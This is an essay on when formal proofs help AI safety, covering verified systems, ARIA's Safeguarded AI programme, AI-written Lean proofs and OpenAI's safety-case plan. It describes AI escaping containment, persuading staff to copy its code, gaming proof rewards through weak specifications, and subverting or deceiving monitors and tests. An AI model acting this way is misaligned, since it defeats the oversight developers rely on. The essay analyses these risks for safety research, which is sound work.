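In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together even if some fail. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave users wrong results, but none in the verified protocols. Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. One of the tools could report success when the program that checked the proofs had crashed.

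These bugs appeared where the proofs depended on unproved assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing kit aimed at such places, and it could detect 13 of the 16. Because of the proofs, the testers had fewer places to check, which saves work even when a guarantee is incomplete.

But most useful software has no such proof. Tony Hoare, who in 1969 published one of the main logics for proving programs correct, asked in 1996 how software had become so reliable without proof. He and others had expected large unverified programs to fail far more often than they did. He credited careful design reviews, extensive testing, years of fixing the errors that users reported, and programs that checked and repaired their own data. He thought formal theory had helped indirectly, by improving programming languages and habits.

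This seriously challenges the view that proof is the only route to safety, but Hoare's explanation depends on feedback. Users of a telephone exchange could report a fault, and its builders could fix it before the next call failed. The explanation is much less reassuring when an attacker is searching for one rare fault, or when the first serious failure is irreversible.

### How much of the risk a proof covers

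Even a perfect proof removes only the risks that its specification covers. If *R* is the risk of failure before anyone does anything, *c* is the share of it that the specification covers, and *v* is the chance that the proof's assumptions hold:

```
remaining risk  =  R × (1 − c × v)
```

Suppose the risk is 10% and the specification covers 30% of it. If the assumptions are certain to hold, the proof removes 3 percentage points and leaves 7%. If they have only an 80% chance of holding, it leaves 7.6%. Testing and monitoring that halve every kind of risk would leave 5% without a proof. Adding them to a proof whose assumptions are certain to hold would leave 3.5%, if they also halve the remaining 7%.

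For alignment, the share of risks a proof covers may matter more than the quality of the proof. A proof that an AI cannot escape through its network connection doesn't stop it from persuading an employee to copy its code onto another computer, or from causing harm through advice that people choose to follow.

### Proofs about the physical world

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that people will not get strong proofs about AI in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so at best it gives a guarantee about an approximation of a physical system, and applying that approximation requires good data about the system's starting state. Dickson thought the most serious threats from AI involve biology and human society, for which nobody can collect enough data or build an accurate enough model. He also doubted that AI would make such modelling much easier in time.

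His last objection was that although anyone with a laptop can recheck a mathematical proof, no file can show that a machine in another country matches the description in the proof. Someone would have to go and inspect the machine. Ammann largely accepts this point in her plan. She lists as an unsolved problem how to give people who receive a proof good reason to believe it is about the actual system "and not some other system".

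Dalrymple and colleagues had already accepted part of the argument about data, noting that a perfect theory of physics is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. But they gave three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. For a complex enough system, though, the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

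They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest. An AI could cause serious harm with one plan that works, but a guarantee has to cover every plan it might try. The AI's knowledge might also be spread through a network that nobody can audit.

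Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because engineers can then criticise and monitor the assumptions. But a test on a real object can reveal something nobody thought to include in a model, as it did with Bird and Layzell's accidental radio.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, objects to the specification rather than the world model, arguing that no person can state an objective so completely that it excludes every harmful possibility. He would settle for AI whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is about what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. A supporter of proofs can answer that a partial specification is still worth having. That is true of the robot and its walls, but a partial specification means a smaller *c*, and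 Minai's objection is then a reason to expect much of the risk to remain.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that people can fully verify a program as simple as a tic-tac-toe player, but argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He thinks the best we can hope for is "safer" AI, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept upper limits on the probability of harm instead of certainty. Hendrycks and Mazeika's arithmetic about nines of reliability suggests that such limits are still valuable.

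Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as one example of how much theory can help. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But some bridges still failed, and builders also relied on materials tests and generous safety margins, so this history supports combining theory with experiment more than it supports formal proof.

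### The Safeguarded AI programme

AI companies have published little research on formal safety guarantees. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found only two on "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs. They did not expect the companies to have much more reason to pursue this research later, and thought progress might be slow without outside funding.

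The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help persuade people to use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper", which would do for a whole AI system what the checker does for the warehouse robot.

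ARIA chose nine teams to work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one team planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. The AI methods existed, but grid operators had not adopted them because they lacked safety guarantees. Another team, at the company HASH, worked on supplies of medicines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on mathematical models of supply chains. This work has to be done before anything can be proved.

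The programme then changed course twice. In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI systems had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this work without the funding. ARIA moved £18 million to the software tools that such AIs would use. It later dropped a second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish.

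Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. Her May 2026 plan runs to the end of 2027. She thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so she has put more emphasis on making society harder to attack. One early idea was a verified firewall for power stations, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send signals over the internet.

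ARIA said it moved the programme from power grids to software chiefly because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It did not report that the physical projects had failed, though Dickson's readers might take the move as a concession. Still, the programme has moved to the area where a world model can come closest to being exact. Dalrymple has also become less hopeful about the larger goal. In January 2026 he told the *Guardian*, as Mint reported in *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time. He thought the next best thing was to control and reduce the harm.

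### Proofs written by AI

The best hope of reducing the work that proofs require is that AI will write them. A proof is often very hard to find but easy to check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write mathematics in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Nobody has to trust the proof's writer, even if it was a misaligned AI.

Dalrymple also sees proof checking as a way to train AIs. A model rewarded for passing a set of tests may learn tricks that work only on those tests. A proof checker is much harder to cheat, because the proof has to cover every case.

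In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public, many with proofs in Lean. The company warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, a risk that Lean's proof checker reduces for the others. Mathematicians would need a very long time to read all the manuscripts, but the checker can verify the formal proofs quickly.

The release is strong evidence that AI can find difficult proofs. It is weaker evidence about how much work a formal guarantee takes, because a theorem in pure mathematics needs no model of the physical world, and its statement is usually much shorter than its proof. But a program's specification can be long. The main specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code it described.

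Short specifications can be wrong too. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that it works:

```
weak specification:    each item in the output is at least as large as the one before
better specification:  the same, and the output contains exactly the items in the input
```

A program that always returns an empty list meets the weak specification, and Lean would accept a proof of that. If an AI writes both the specification and the program, and its training rewards it for every proof the checker accepts, it may learn to choose specifications that are easy to meet. Ammann recognises this danger, writing that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI does more of the proving. Her programme funds tools that would show people surprising examples, such as the empty list, before they approve a specification.

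A formal guarantee takes at least as much work as deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Suppose a project like seL4 takes 20 person-years, four of them spent on those decisions. If AI cuts the other 16 to a tenth, the total falls to 5.6 person-years. It can't fall below four, however good AI becomes at proofs, unless AI also helps people write and check specifications.

For systems controlled by neural networks, Ammann hopes AI will find "certificates", mathematical objects that are easier to check than to find. One kind, the Lyapunov function, assigns a number to every state of a system, rather like its energy. If the number always falls until the system reaches a safe resting state, the system has to end up there. An AI could search for such a function for a power grid's controller, and a small checking program could confirm that it works. The check would apply only to the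 mathematical model of the grid, so engineers would still have to find out whether the real grid behaves like the model.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Most evidence about the safety of AI is less exact than this. Companies in some other industries present evidence of safety in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A safety case can include a proof, but it can also use tests, inspections and expert judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or use.

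OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and a further escape from its restrictions in September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

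The documents would cover three subjects:

- Alignment training. Developers would look for flawed tasks that reward cheating, and would track how often a model recognises that it is in a test.
- Containment. They would attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, and repair any gaps. They would also keep records of the models' actions that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring. A system would watch for misaligned actions and send urgent alerts to a person on call.

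*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review these documents. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then read the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also stop automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time.

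The people who write safety cases usually want the project to go ahead, and the dissenting report and the vetoes address this weakness. But all the reviewers named in the proposal work for OpenAI. The guidelines also don't cover how models are used after training, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out fully.

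By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

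One of the four is Apollo Research, whose team will assess whether:

1. training gave the models a reason to subvert their developers' safeguards;
2. strong tests and simulated attacks can provoke subversion;
3. the models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them;
4. people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The answers depend on one another. A clean record in use is reassuring only if Apollo's team would have noticed an attempt, so a bad answer to the fourth question would undermine the third. The answer to the second is subject to the usual limits of testing, including that models may be able to tell when they are being tested. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. As with the two detectors, this works well only if the layers don't tend to fail together, and a capable model trying to deceive its developers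 could defeat several of them for the same reason.

None of these measures is a formal proof, but containment is a good place to add one. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. If they fail, they may have missed a way out that a later model will find. A proof that no program inside the sandbox can send data outside would also cover attacks nobody has tried, as long as the hardware and the unverified code around the sandbox behaved as the proof assumes. The bugs Fonseca found suggest testers should concentrate on those parts.

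### Conditions under which a guarantee pays

A simple calculation shows when a proof is worth buying. If a failure would cost a sum *L*, the proof is worth about:

```
value of the proof  =  L × R × c × v
```

Suppose a company has a 10% risk of losing £100 million. If the specification covers 30% of that risk and the assumptions have a 90% chance of holding, the proof is worth £2.7 million. The company should not pay £5 million for it, but should pay £1 million if AI lowers the price that far. The loss from a catastrophe has no agreed price, so in that case it is better to compare the proof with what the same people could achieve in other ways, such as the testing programme that halved every risk.

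Proof is the better choice when failures would be very damaging and testing is a poor way to find them because they are rare, irreversible or caused by an attacker. If errors are frequent, visible and easy to fix, Hoare's methods are usually better.

People also need a readable specification that covers much of the danger, which is fairly achievable for isolation between programs but not at all for "do not harm anyone". Trying to write the specification can be useful even if nobody finishes the proof, or if the proof shows that a design fails, as in the 2015 work on the shutdown button.

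The guarantee's assumptions have to hold where people use the system, or someone has to notice quickly when they stop holding. A sensor that measures how well the robot's brakes work would make its guarantee more reliable, because the robot could slow down on a wet floor. Nobody has an equivalent sensor for most of the ways an AI might affect a society.

Finally, the system should be small, widely used and slow to change. Twenty person-years of effort is reasonable for a kernel that runs on millions of devices for a decade, but not for a program that its developers will replace in a month. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and little of a proof about one network's parameters would apply to the next. A proof about the sandbox or the firewall would remain valid when a new model arrived, as long as it didn't depend on assumptions about what the model could do.
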